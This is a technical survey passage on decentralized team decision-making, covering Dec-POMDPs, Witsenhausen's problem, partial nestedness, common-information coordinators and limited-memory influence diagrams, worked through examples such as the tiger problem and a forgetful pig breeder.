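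Agents who pooled their sounds would do far better. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives the best centralized value as 59.817. The plan that achieves it is to open a door as soon as the two agents hear the same side in the same step. If $V$ is the value of that plan, then

$$V = -2 + 0.9\,\big(13.325 + 0.745 \times 0.9V + 0.255V\big),$$

where 13.325 is the expected reward from opening the door when the sounds agree, counting the other cases as zero. Solving for $V$ gives 59.817.

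Randomizing can help agents with limited memory. An agent with a single memory state must do the same thing at every step unless it chooses its actions at random. A random signal that all the agents can see is even more useful, because they can use it to coordinate even though it tells them nothing about the world. In the tiger experiments of *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2007), a shared signal with two values greatly improved the controllers that the main method found.

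Fixing the amount of memory in advance makes the search manageable, but the best controller of a given size may perform much worse than the best unrestricted rule. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* presents a method that can find a locally optimal set of finite-memory rules, rather than the best set, in polynomial time.

### Training together, acting apart

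In all these methods, one planner who knows the whole model computes everyone's rules, and the agents then carry them out separately.

Researchers use the same division of labour when nobody has a model and the agents must learn by trial and error. In centralized training for decentralized execution, the learning algorithm can use all the agents' observations and actions during training. One common design trains a "critic", a program that uses everything the agents have seen to estimate how well the team is doing. These estimates guide changes to each agent's rule, and the designers remove the critic before the agents start work.

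Central training also helps with a problem that a shared reward creates. When one agent opens the treasure's door and the other listens, the team receives a reward of 9, with no record of who earned it. An agent may then fail to learn anything useful because its teammates' successes hide that it isn't contributing. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*.

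They trained a central model to summarize what a whole team had seen and done, then trained local models to produce similar summaries from one agent's data. On a new task, each agent uses its local summary to look up similar past episodes, which guide its next action without further training. In a foraging game and battles in the video game StarCraft, their teams adapted to unfamiliar tasks faster than teams trained by existing methods.

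Their agents do see the team's reward after each step, unlike agents in a standard Dec-POMDP. This would be a large advantage in the tiger problem. A listening agent could infer from a reward of +9 that the other had just opened a door and found the treasure, and therefore that the tiger had moved.

Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, apply central training to teams of language models and train each agent to predict both its partners' actions and the state of the task. Such training can bring agents closer to the best separate rules, but it can't improve on those rules. In the three-step tiger problem, two agents can't get an expected reward above 5.19 unless they share some of what they hear.

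## Sharing part of the information: nested teams and the imaginary coordinator

The tiger agents so far have shared either nothing or everything, but most real teams share only part of their information. Partial sharing improves the results a team can get. It can also make the best rules far easier to find if members know whatever was known to the colleagues who influenced their observations, or if all members have enough information in common.

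### Correcting for a colleague's action

In a partially nested team, anyone whose observations depend on a colleague's action also knows what that colleague knew. Ho and Chu proved that such a team is equivalent to a static one, even though its members can affect what others observe.

The two power stations show how this works. Suppose operator 1 now adjusts first, and operator 2's meter shows only the imbalance that remains, $y_2 = x - u_1 + n_2$. Operator 2 also receives operator 1's reading $y_1$. The operators agreed on operator 1's rule $g_1$ in advance, so operator 2 can compute the adjustment and add it back:

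$$\hat y_2 = y_2 + g_1(y_1) = x + n_2.$$

This corrected reading is what the meter would have shown if operator 1 had done nothing. Operator 2 can compute either reading from the other, so it makes no difference which of them the rule uses. The team can therefore do exactly what a static team could do if operator 1 saw $y_1$ and operator 2 saw $y_1$ and $\hat y_2$. The cost function is the same as before, so Radner's theorem applies and the best rules are linear:

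$$u_1 = \frac{y_1}{6}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{y_1}{12} + \frac{\hat y_2}{6} = \frac{y_1}{9} + \frac{y_2}{6}.$$

For example, if operator 1 reads 12, the first adjustment is 2. If operator 2's meter then shows 4, the corrected reading is 6 and the second adjustment is 2. The expected cost is 0.583, compared with 0.600 when each operator has only their own reading of the imbalance and 0.556 when each has both readings.

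Operator 1 has no reason to signal, because operator 2 already knows everything that the adjustment could reveal. In Witsenhausen's problem, controller 2 doesn't know $x_0$, so the structure is not partially nested.

Ho and Chu point out that the conversion to a static team works for any cost function. It also works without Gaussian quantities, although the best rules for the static team may then be nonlinear. The rules must be deterministic, because knowing what a colleague knew doesn't reveal what the colleague did if the colleague chose at random, but a team can do just as well with deterministic rules as with randomized ones.

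The same method works when several people act at each stage. Başar notes in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that if everyone at the second stage receives all the readings from the first, one can solve the problem as a sequence of static teams.

### A chain of three

A third operator now joins the first two, with a meter that shows what remains after both of their adjustments. To correct the reading for those adjustments, operator 3 has to work out $u_1$ and $u_2$. The table shows what happens when one link is missing.

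| Operator 2 also knows | Operator 3 also knows | Partially nested? |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Yes |
| Nothing else | $y_1$ and $y_2$ | No: operator 2 can't work out $u_1$ |
| $y_1$ | $y_1$ | No: operator 3 can't work out $u_2$ |
| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | No: operator 3 can't work out $u_1$, or $u_2$, which depends on $y_1$ |

In the last case, operator 2 passes on their own meter reading but not the message from operator 1, so operator 3 lacks part of what operator 2 knew.

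Reporting actions without the readings behind them is not enough. Suppose controller 2 in Witsenhausen's problem learns the exact shift $u_1$, but not $x_0$. Controller 1 can then shift the machine by one hundredth of $x_0$, and controller 2 can multiply the shift by 100 to recover $x_0$. At the standard values, the cost is 0.0001. A smaller shift lowers the cost further, but a shift of zero reveals nothing about $x_0$ and brings the cost back to about 0.96. No rule is best, because controller 1 can always lower the cost by using a smaller nonzero shift.

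Witsenhausen's problem has two equally good linear rules with worse ones between them, and in 1968 he asked whether such multiple minima were related to the failure of linear rules. Control theorists later found a condition, quadratic invariance, under which the search for the best linear rules is a convex problem and so has no inferior local minima. It requires that if member $k$ sees a reading that depends on member $j$'s action, $k$ also sees every reading that $j$ sees. Rotkowitz (2008), in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*, proved that this condition is equivalent to partial nestedness wherever both are defined.

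The result concerns information structures, so it doesn't rule out exceptions for particular cost functions. Lu and Li's theorem shows one such exception, in which linear rules are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem when shifting is penalized heavily enough. The connection between information structure and the optimality of linear rules can also fail when the cost is not an expected square. Rotkowitz cites a problem with central information in which nonlinear rules do better, and a version of Witsenhausen's problem with a worst-case criterion in which linear rules are optimal.

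### Delays

A designer can use partial nestedness to work out how fast messages must travel. Ho and Chu consider two connected systems, each with its own controller, whose controllers share everything they know with a one-step delay. An action in one system also takes one step to affect readings in the other. By then, the second controller has received what the first knew when it acted, so the structure is partially nested and linear rules are optimal in the Gaussian quadratic case.

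If a third system is connected to the first only through the second, an action in the first takes two steps to affect the third, so information can also take two steps to pass between their controllers. In general, information has to travel between controllers at least as fast as the effects of their actions travel between systems.

If messages are slower than this, a controller sees the effects of actions it can't yet explain. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) report in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* that static team theory has been applied successfully to one-step delays but remains difficult to extend to arbitrary delays.

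### Making a team static without nesting

In *Another look at the nonclassical information structure problem*, Ho and Chang (1980) concluded that when observations are linear, only partially nested structures are equivalent to a static structure. Witsenhausen later proved that a very large class of dynamic teams can be converted into static ones. The two results are compatible because they use different notions of equivalence. Ho and Chu's method corrects the observations without changing the cost function, while Witsenhausen's changes the cost function instead.

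His own 1968 problem shows how the conversion works. The gauge reading $y$ is Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the machine's position $x_1$. Imagine instead that $y$ is centred on zero and has nothing to do with the machine. To compensate, multiply the cost $c$ in each case by the probability density of that reading in the real problem, divided by its density in the imaginary one:

$$E[c] = E_0\big[\,c\; e^{\,x_1 y - x_1^2/2}\,\big].$$

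Here $E_0$ is the average in the imaginary problem. If the reading is 4, the multiplier is about 1,800 for a machine at $+5$ and almost zero for a machine at $-5$. The two averages are equal for every pair of rules, so the same rules are optimal in both problems. The imaginary team is static, because controller 1 no longer affects what controller 2 sees.

But the multiplier makes the cost neither quadratic nor convex. If the reading is 0 and controller 2 does nothing, the afternoon cost changes from $x_1^2$, which is convex, to $x_1^2e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which rises from 0 to about 0.74 at $x_1 = 1.4$ and falls to about 0.0001 at $x_1 = 5$. The large error at 5 adds little to the cost because a machine at 5 almost never produces a reading of 0. Radner's theorem does not apply to a cost of this shape.

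The conversion therefore changes a problem's form without making it easier. According to Yüksel (2020), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, it always works when the observations take countably many values, as they do in the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for the converted problem would also solve the original, so the converted problem must be just as hard.

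Theorists use the conversion mainly for proofs. Zhu and Başar used it to prove that optimal rules exist for their chains of controllers, but it didn't give them a formula for those rules. Telsang and colleagues used a change of measure of this kind to derive two equations that the best pair of rules in Witsenhausen's problem must satisfy. They also present a theorem that these equations have a unique solution. This can't be true at the standard values, because both of the best linear pairs satisfy the equations. Nonlinear pairs do much better than either of these.

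### The imaginary coordinator

The common information approach depends only on what all the members know, whereas partial nestedness depends on who influences whom. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces the approach with a static team of two. Both members see a public signal, and each also sees a private one and chooses one of two actions. Each signal has two possible values, so each member can face four situations and has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. A full search has to compare $16^2 = 256$ pairs of rules.

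An imaginary coordinator who sees only the public signal gives each member a prescription, which is a function from private information to action, such as "act if your private signal is 1". The coordinator can't choose the actions directly because the right action also depends on the members' private signals. Each member has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the public signal. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value separately, checking 32 pairs instead of 256. The result is the same because a rule for using both signals is a list of prescriptions, one for each value of the public signal.

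The approach is more valuable when the team acts repeatedly. An agent in the tiger problem can't plan from its belief about the tiger alone, because it also has to predict what the other agent will do. The coordinator chose the prescriptions, so it knows how each agent will respond to each possible sound. It is a single decision-maker whose hidden state is the tiger's location and everyone's private information, whose observation is whatever the agents share, and whose action is a set of prescriptions.

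A single decision-maker with perfect memory can use dynamic programming. If $\pi$ is the coordinator's belief about the hidden state, $\gamma_i$ is the prescription for member $i$, and $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, then the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n} E\big[\,R_t + V_{t+1}(\pi')\;\big|\;\pi, \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the belief after the members next share information. The equation has the same form as the one for a single agent, except that the coordinator chooses functions instead of actions.

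### One step of the tiger problem

Suppose the two tiger agents learn each other's sounds one step late. They have three steps and listen at the first two. Before the third, both know the first pair of sounds, and each has also heard a second sound that the other doesn't yet know. A prescription assigns one of three actions to each of the two possible private sounds, so each agent has $3^2 = 9$ prescriptions, and there are 81 pairs of prescriptions.

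If both first sounds came from the left, the coordinator believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is there. If they came from different sides, the probability is 0.5. The table shows the expected reward of the last step when both agents receive the same prescription.

| Prescription | First sounds both left | First sounds differed |
|---|---|---|
| Listen, whatever you have just heard | −2 | **−2** |
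| Open right, whatever you have just heard | **17.9** | −15 |
| Open right if you have just heard left, otherwise listen | 15.3 | −5.8 |
| Open the door opposite the sound you have just heard | −12.2 | −12.2 |

The figures in bold are the best among all 81 pairs. In both cases, the agents should ignore their latest sounds. After two sounds from the left, an agent who has just heard a sound from the right has some reason to hesitate. But the other agent doesn't know about that sound and will probably open the door anyway, so the team does better if both open it.

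The first sounds agree with probability 0.745, so the expected total is

$$-4 + 0.745 \times 17.886 - 0.255 \times 2 = 8.815.$$

The best plan with delayed sharing earns about 8.8, compared with 5.19 when agents share nothing and 13.0 when they share immediately.

The coordinator also shortens the search. By the third step, each agent knows three sounds, two of its own and one of the other's, so it can face eight situations and has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules. A direct search would compare about 43 million pairs of rules. The coordinator checks only 81 pairs for each of the four possible combinations of shared sounds, or 324 in all.

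### Why nobody has to play the coordinator

The coordinator uses only information that every member has, so each member can do the coordinator's calculations alone. Mahajan and Mannan therefore describe it as fictitious. After two shared sounds from the left, each agent in the tiger problem can compute the belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, find the best pair of prescriptions, and follow its own half. Each agent then knows how the other will respond to whatever it has just heard, without knowing what that was.

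The members do have to agree on the method in advance, including how to break ties. If each shipyard manager picked one of the two equally good pairs of rules at random, both might accept every order.

The agents also have to adopt the coordinator's belief together. Suppose agent 2's rule depends on the order in which it received the shared sounds, even though the order carries no information about the tiger. Agent 1 then has to remember the order too, so that it can predict what agent 2 will do. Nayyar and colleagues point out that studying one agent at a time, with the others' rules fixed arbitrarily, can't show that such details are unnecessary. The coordinator can ignore them because it chooses all the agents' prescriptions at once.

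### What private information costs

The number of prescriptions grows very quickly with the amount of private information. In the tiger problem, it depends on how late the agents share their sounds:

| Delay in steps | Private situations per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 43 million |
| 4 | 16 | 43 million | $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ |

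With no delay, a prescription is an action, and the method becomes ordinary central planning. With a fixed delay, the number of pairs of prescriptions stays the same however long the problem lasts. But the coordinator still has to compare the pairs for each belief it might hold, which is why Mahajan and Mannan consider such problems significantly harder than centralized ones.

It helps if members can ignore most of their private information. Mahajan and Mannan give the example of two devices sending packets over one channel. Each can store a single packet and sees only its own store. If both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. The channel is also sometimes busy for other reasons. Both devices learn afterwards who transmitted and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy.

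A device's private information includes the whole history of its store. But when packets arrive at the two devices independently, only the present contents matter, whatever rule the other device follows. A device without a packet can't transmit, so each device has two possible prescriptions, "transmit if you have a packet" and "stay silent", and the coordinator has four pairs to compare.

In one example, with a reward of 1 for each success and a cost of 0.4 for each attempt, the best plan after a report of a busy channel is for both devices to stay silent for two steps, then let whichever is more likely to have a packet transmit. When an attempt costs only 0.1, it is sometimes better for both to transmit and risk a collision. If the arrivals were not independent, this simplification would fail, and the private information would keep growing.

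Sharing in one direction also reduces the number of prescriptions, because everything the less informed member knows is common information. *A Dynamic Program for a Team of Two Agents with Nested Information* (2021) uses this to simplify the last step for such teams.

The nesting in *A Dynamic Program for a Team of Two Agents with Nested Information* differs from partial nestedness. Even with one-way sharing, partial nestedness fails if the better-informed member's actions affect what the other sees later.

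Suppose that in the two-step tiger problem agent 2 learns both sounds at once and agent 1 hears only its own. Agent 2 can then work out what agent 1 will do and choose the best reply. The best plan is for agent 1 to open the door opposite its sound and for agent 2 to open the same door, even if agent 2 heard a sound from the other side. This plan earns 7.5, compared with −4 without sharing and 10.815 with full sharing. It doesn't use agent 2's own sound, so the whole gain over no sharing comes from agent 2 knowing what agent 1 will do.

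If the members share no information, the coordinator sees nothing. Its prescriptions are then complete decision rules, and its belief depends only on the rules it has already chosen. Dynamic programming still works, but each step requires a search through all the rules for that step, so it saves little computation. Yüksel provides a dynamic program for every team that acts in a fixed order, with or without common information. This program is useful for proving that optimal rules exist, but it doesn't make the worst cases any easier to solve.

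The coordinator also needs a perfect memory. Nayyar and colleagues assume that the members never lose anything from their shared memory, because otherwise the coordinator could not update its belief at each step. Information therefore counts as common only if every member knows it now and will know it at every later step. For one person who forgets between decisions, the common information is only what she will never forget. If she keeps no records, that may be only the plan she made at the start.

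## The forgetful pig breeder: one person modelled as a team

Lauritzen and Nilsson illustrated limited memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) with a fictional pig breeder who keeps no records of individual pigs. More realistic versions of the problem had motivated their work.

The breeder raises each pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig fetches 1,000 Danish kroner as a breeding animal, and a pig with a certain disease fetches 300 for slaughter. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig, and the breeder then decides whether to have it injected with a drug that costs 100. One pig in ten has the disease in the first month. The test is positive for 80 percent of ill pigs and 10 percent of healthy ones. The injection protects healthy pigs and helps ill ones recover:

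| Probability of being ill next month | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Pig is healthy now | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pig is ill now | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The breeder wants to maximize the expected sale price minus the expected cost of injections.

### The same problem with and without memory

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for uncertain quantities, such as the pig's health each month and the test results. Decision nodes stand for choices, here the three decisions about injections. Value nodes stand for the parts of the payoff, which add up to the total. An arrow into a chance node means its probabilities depend on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that, when choosing, the decision-maker knows the value of the node where the arrow starts.

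Ordinary influence diagrams assume that decisions come in one fixed order and that the decision-maker forgets nothing. The third decision about the pig therefore has five arrows into it, from all three tests and both earlier injection decisions. In a LIMID, the decision-maker knows only the variables with arrows into the current decision. If the breeder keeps no records, each decision has one arrow into it, from that month's test. The breeder still knows the pig's age and so can follow a different rule each month.

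Lauritzen and Nilsson give these expected incomes per pig:

| Strategy | Expected income |
|---|---|
| Always inject | 586 |
| Never inject | 669 |
| Inject after every positive test | 718 |
| Best without records | 727 |
| Best with full records | 729 |

The best strategy without records is to do nothing in the first month and to inject the pig after a positive test in the second and third. Before rounding, this strategy earns 726.8 kroner per pig, compared with 729.2 with full records, so keeping full records pays only if it costs less than about 2.4 kroner per pig.

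Lauritzen and Nilsson give the correct value for the best strategy with records, 729, but describe the strategy incorrectly. In their description, the breeder injects in the second month if the first two tests were both positive, and in the third month if the third test is positive or both of the first two were. With their own probabilities, this earns about 726, less than the best strategy without records. To earn 729, the breeder has to inject in the third month if either the second or the third test is positive. Since the second month's rule uses the first two tests and the third month's rule uses the last two, the breeder only needs to remember the previous month's test.

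Forgetting changes what the breeder should do even before anything important is forgotten. Suppose the first test is negative and the second positive, so that the pig is ill with probability 0.69. A breeder with records should wait a month and then inject, whatever the third test shows, because an earlier injection would lose part of its effect before the sale. A breeder without records will have forgotten the positive test by the third month, so they can't postpone the injection in this way and should inject at once.

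### Three decisions, three team members

The breeder without records has the same problem as three people who each see the pig once and never talk to each other. The terms match as follows:

| LIMID | Team |
|---|---|
| A decision node | A member |
| The arrows into that node | What the member knows |
| A policy for one decision | The member's decision rule |
| A strategy | A set of decision rules, one per member |
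| The sum of the value nodes | The team's payoff |
| A local maximum strategy | A person-by-person optimal set of rules |
| A global maximum strategy | A team-optimal set of rules |

Lauritzen and Nilsson call a strategy a local maximum if changing only one of its policies never increases the expected payoff. If a different team member makes each decision, this is exactly the condition that Marschak and Radner used for the shipyard managers.

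The team is dynamic because an injection in one month affects the next month's test. It is not partially nested, since the member who acts in the second month doesn't know the first test result, which may have determined whether the pig received an injection.

This correspondence requires the breeder to know the pig's age, just as forgetful Ana had to know which day it was. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. A forgetful person doesn't remember an earlier observation or choice, while an absent-minded person doesn't remember whether an earlier decision was made at all. An absent-minded breeder who uses one rule for all three months does best by injecting after every positive test, which earns 718 kroner. Knowing the age is thus worth nearly 9 kroner, more than three times as much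 as full records.

Absent-mindedness can also make it worthwhile to act at random. Fox and colleagues use the well-known example of a driver who passes two identical exits and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. A driver who forgets everything except which exit is ahead can still get 4. If the driver can't tell the exits apart and leaves at each with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

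$$4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 4/3, whereas the best deterministic rule, never exiting, gets 1. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomizing. A merely forgetful agent doesn't either, because it can follow a separate rule for each decision.

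### Improving one month at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson look for good strategies by improving one rule at a time, a method they call single policy updating. It stops when a full round of updates brings no improvement. If each update chooses a deterministic rule, the method always reaches a local maximum, because the payoff never falls and there are finitely many deterministic strategies.

The pig example starts with a breeder who tosses a coin each month, which earns 644. Choosing the best rule for the third month raises this to 667. Improving the second month's rule raises it to 690, and improving the first month's raises it to 727. Going through the three months again changes nothing.

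There are only 64 deterministic strategies without records, so Lauritzen and Nilsson could check them all. Injecting after a positive test is the best rule for the third month, whatever happens earlier. The table gives the expected income when the third month follows this rule. It omits the unattractive rule of injecting only after a *negative* test.

| First month | Second month: never inject | Second month: inject if positive | Second month: always inject |
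|---|---|---|---|
| Never inject | 724 | **727** | 686 |
| Inject if positive | 716 | 718 | 674 |
| Always inject | 655 | 653 | 603 |

From every other cell, changing one month's rule can increase the income, so the method can't get stuck at an inferior strategy here, although it could in the shipyard.

A small addition would create the same difficulty for the pig breeder. Suppose the breeder can mark a pig's ear in the second month at no cost and see the mark in the third, but currently makes no marks and ignores them. Making marks would achieve nothing while the third month's rule ignores them, and looking for marks would achieve nothing while there are none. Doing both would not help if the breeder still injects after a positive second test. With all three changes, the breeder marks the pig after a positive second test instead of injecting it, then injects it in the third month if it has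 a mark or the third test is positive. This earns about 728.9, almost as much as keeping full records.

Detwarasiti and Shachter call a strategy *k*-stable if no change to any *k* of its rules would improve it. A local maximum strategy is 1-stable, and an optimal strategy is stable even when all its rules can change. The strategy without ear marks is 2-stable but not 3-stable.

They also distinguish decisions from the people who make them. If one team member makes several decisions, person-by-person optimality requires that no joint change to all of that member's rules would help, which is stricter than 1-stability. If the breeder counts as one member with three decisions, person-by-person optimality would mean full optimality. It matches the definition of local maximum strategies only if the breeder counts as three members, one for each decision.

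### What the graph adds

Team theorists usually described an information structure in formulas. A LIMID shows it with arrows, and an algorithm can exploit their pattern.

The most immediate benefit is local computation. To update one rule, Lauritzen and Nilsson divide the graph into small overlapping clusters of variables and pass summaries between them, which avoids listing every possible history. With full memory, one cluster has to contain all the tests and decisions, so it grows every month, whereas without records the largest cluster stays the same size. If the breeder made twelve monthly decisions, the rule for the last one would have to cover $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, combinations of tests and earlier decisions with full memory, but only two possible test results without it.

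How much a decision-maker remembers can determine whether a problem is solvable. In *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, Zhang (1994) describes a model of treatment for acute abdominal pain with six items of information at each of ten times. By the last decision, a doctor who forgets nothing has 69 items to consider, including the nine earlier decisions. If each item has two possible values, a complete rule for that decision needs $2^{69}$ entries. A doctor who looks back only one period needs a rule with 8,192.

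A decision-maker can forget some information without lowering the best attainable payoff. Zhang gives the example of an oil company that runs a seismic test, decides whether to drill, and later decides how to sell the oil. Once the company knows the quantity and quality of the oil it has produced, the test result no longer matters for sales, so one can remove the arrow from the test to the sales decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson give an algorithm that removes all such arrows, and prove that the final diagram doesn't depend on the order of removal. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs*, had already used the idea to reduce the time and memory needed to solve ordinary influence diagrams, which assume that nothing is forgotten.

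The graph can also show when improving one rule at a time is certain to find the best strategy. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision extremal if, given what the decision-maker knows and chooses there, nothing known or done at the other decisions matters for the payoffs that the choice can still affect. An extremal decision has a rule that is best whatever the other rules are. The algorithm finds that rule, treats the decision as a chance node that follows it, and then looks for another extremal decision. If it can deal with every decision this way, the diagram is soluble, and one round of updating in the right order finds the best strategy.

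All ordinary influence diagrams are soluble, and for them the procedure amounts to working backwards from the last decision. The round must start from random rules, so that every situation has some chance of arising. Otherwise, any action would count as best in a situation that never arises, and the action chosen might be a bad one once the other rules change. Detwarasiti and Shachter's remedy for the shipyard relies on the same idea.

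The pig LIMID is not soluble because, in the third month, the earlier tests and injections still carry information about the pig's health that the latest test does not. Lauritzen and Nilsson add arrows so that the breeder also knows the pig's true health in the previous month, along with that month's test and injection decision. No real breeder could know the true health, but the new diagram is soluble, and its best strategy earns 732 kroner. Extra information can't lower the best attainable payoff, so no strategy without records can earn more than 732. One would therefore know that 727 was within 5 kroner of the best even without checking all 64 strategies.

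This graphical test complements Radner's theorem for smooth convex teams. The two power stations fail the test because the cost of one operator's adjustment depends on the other's, but improving one rule at a time still finds the optimum because the cost is convex. The test uses only the arrows in the diagram, so when a diagram passes, the guarantee holds for every choice of probabilities and payoffs, whereas Radner's theorem depends on the shape of the cost. A problem that satisfies neither condition may still have no inferior local maxima, as the pig example shows.

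### What the graph does not remove

If a diagram isn't soluble, single policy updating has the same weakness as in any team. The alternative is to search for an exact solution, but *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* proves that this is NP-hard even if each variable has only a few possible values and the graph has low treewidth, which roughly means it is close to a tree. If variables can have any number of values, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation, unless P equals NP.

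Solving a LIMID is hard, but less so than solving a Dec-POMDP, where a single rule may be exponentially long. In a LIMID with few arrows into each decision, the rules are short tables, and if the graph is also close to a tree, one can quickly compute the payoff of any given strategy. The problem is still hard because there are so many strategies to compare.

Exact methods can nevertheless solve fairly large examples. The algorithm in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ possible strategies. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) describes a robot moving through a maze. The robot can sense only the walls next to it and forgets its earlier readings. Many places look alike to its sensors, and it sometimes fails to move as intended.

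Their search merges histories that the robot can't tell apart, since it must act the same way after each of them. To discard poor plans early, they compute how well the robot could do if it knew its exact location. As with the bound of 732 for the pig breeder, assuming extra knowledge makes the calculation easier.

### One individual or several players

Detwarasiti and Shachter drew the shipyard as an influence diagram whose six nodes are two prices, three decisions and the profit. Each manager's decision has arrows from that manager's own price and from the dock supervisor's decision. No arrow runs from one manager's price to the other's decision, though installing a telephone line would add one.

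According to Detwarasiti and Shachter, such a team can be modelled either as an individual with imperfect recall or as a game in which all players receive the same payoff. The two approaches differ only in what counts as a solution. The shipyard plan that earns 10.8 is an equilibrium of the game, but an individual who makes all three decisions would choose the plan that earns 11.3.

Detwarasiti and Shachter prefer the first approach because one can always imagine a single person who owns every decision in the game. General methods for solving games also don't use the fact that everyone has the same payoff. In their example, 16 of the 512 possible strategies are optimal. These 16 differ only in what the managers would do if the supervisor moved the infrastructure, which never happens under any of them.

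Imperfect recall causes further problems when there is an opponent. In matching pennies, two people each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. Fox and colleagues describe a version in which Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten it. If his two choices differ, he loses.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If Bob always plays heads, Alice can beat him every time. If he tosses a coin on each occasion, he contradicts himself half the time and his expected payoff is −0.5, which is the most he can guarantee by randomizing separately. But if he tosses one coin before the game to choose a complete plan, and remembers the plan, he can guarantee an expected payoff of zero.

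In a game against an opponent, a forgetful person or a team may need a shared source of randomness. Game theorists still use the equivalence between a forgetful person and a team. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that a single agent with imperfect recall can represent a team with limited communication. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) applies this to poker with two colluding players. An imaginary coordinator prescribes an action for each card that a player might hold. If the colluding players had the same information, the coordinator would have perfect recall.

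### Two literatures that met late

LIMIDs use the same mathematics as team theory, but the citations don't suggest that one grew out of the other. Zhang's 1994 thesis proposed decision networks, which already dropped the assumptions that decisions come in a fixed order and that nothing is forgotten. One reason was that cooperating decision-makers may be unable to communicate. In an example from the thesis, an oil company's headquarters decides whether to drill, and separate departments then set the sales policies for oil and gas. Another reason was that a robot may have only a few bits of memory. The thesis brought together teams and limited memory, as Witsenhausen had done in 1968, but its bibliography of 93 works includes nothing by Marschak, Radner, Witsenhausen, or Ho and Chu.

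Zhang credits the idea to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, whose 1984 article set out influence diagrams. They called the assumption of a fixed order the "single decision maker condition" and suggested that it might fail with several decision-makers. They didn't pursue this, probably because they solved a diagram by turning it into a decision tree, which requires both assumptions.

Zhang, Qi and Poole presented the theory in a journal article, *A computational theory of decision networks*, again with "multiple cooperative agents". Lauritzen and Nilsson cite this article and correct two of its results, which left out the need to start from random rules. They compare single policy updating to Howard's policy iteration, a 1960 method for a single decision-maker who sees the state. They also thank Erik Jørgensen, a colleague at Foulum, for starting the research and adapting the pig example.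 None of the twenty works they cite is by a team theorist.

Detwarasiti and Shachter made the connection four years later. They cite Zhang's work and the LIMID article alongside Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, from which they take the shipyard example and the idea of person-by-person optimality. They don't mention Witsenhausen or Ho and Chu. A missing citation doesn't prove that someone was unaware of earlier work, but the documented origins of LIMIDs are in influence diagrams and Markov decision processes, and the first documented link to team theory dates from 2005.

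### Information without arrows

Witsenhausen's later work influenced graphical models more directly. In the 1970s he developed what he called the intrinsic model, which describes who knows what without arrows or a fixed order of decisions. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) explicitly builds on it.

The model starts with the set of all configurations, each of which specifies everything that chance determines and every member's action. Each member has an information field that describes which configurations the member can tell apart. If there are finitely many configurations, the field sorts them into groups, and the member's decision rule must prescribe the same action for every configuration in a group. In the second month, for example, the forgetful breeder has two groups, one for a positive test and one for a negative test.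 With perfect records, the breeder would have more, smaller groups.

The intrinsic model can represent any LIMID, as well as cases that arrows describe badly. Suppose the breeder looks up last month's record only if the current test is positive. A diagram needs an arrow from the record to the decision, even though the record makes no difference when the test is negative. In the intrinsic model, the breeder's information field can be defined so that it separates configurations by last month's record only where the current test is positive. Or suppose a coin toss decides which of two people acts first, and the second sees what the first has done. Each person's action may influence the other's, so the arrows would form a cycle, which a LIMID doesn't allow. In the intrinsic model, each person can distinguish the other's actions only when the toss makes that person act second.

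Heymann and colleagues apply this to causal reasoning, where the aim is to predict the effect of an intervention from data collected without it. Records from a farm where only pigs with positive tests receive the drug might show that injected pigs are ill more often than others, but injecting every pig wouldn't necessarily make more of them ill. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for deriving such effects from a causal graph, when they can be derived.

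In the version by Heymann and colleagues, every variable, like a team member, has an information field that limits what it can depend on. They show that the three rules then reduce to a single condition, which one can test by checking whether two sets overlap. The condition also applies to systems with cycles, and in one of their cyclic examples it identifies an independence that an earlier method for cycles misses.

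## Copies of one AI model that cannot exchange messages

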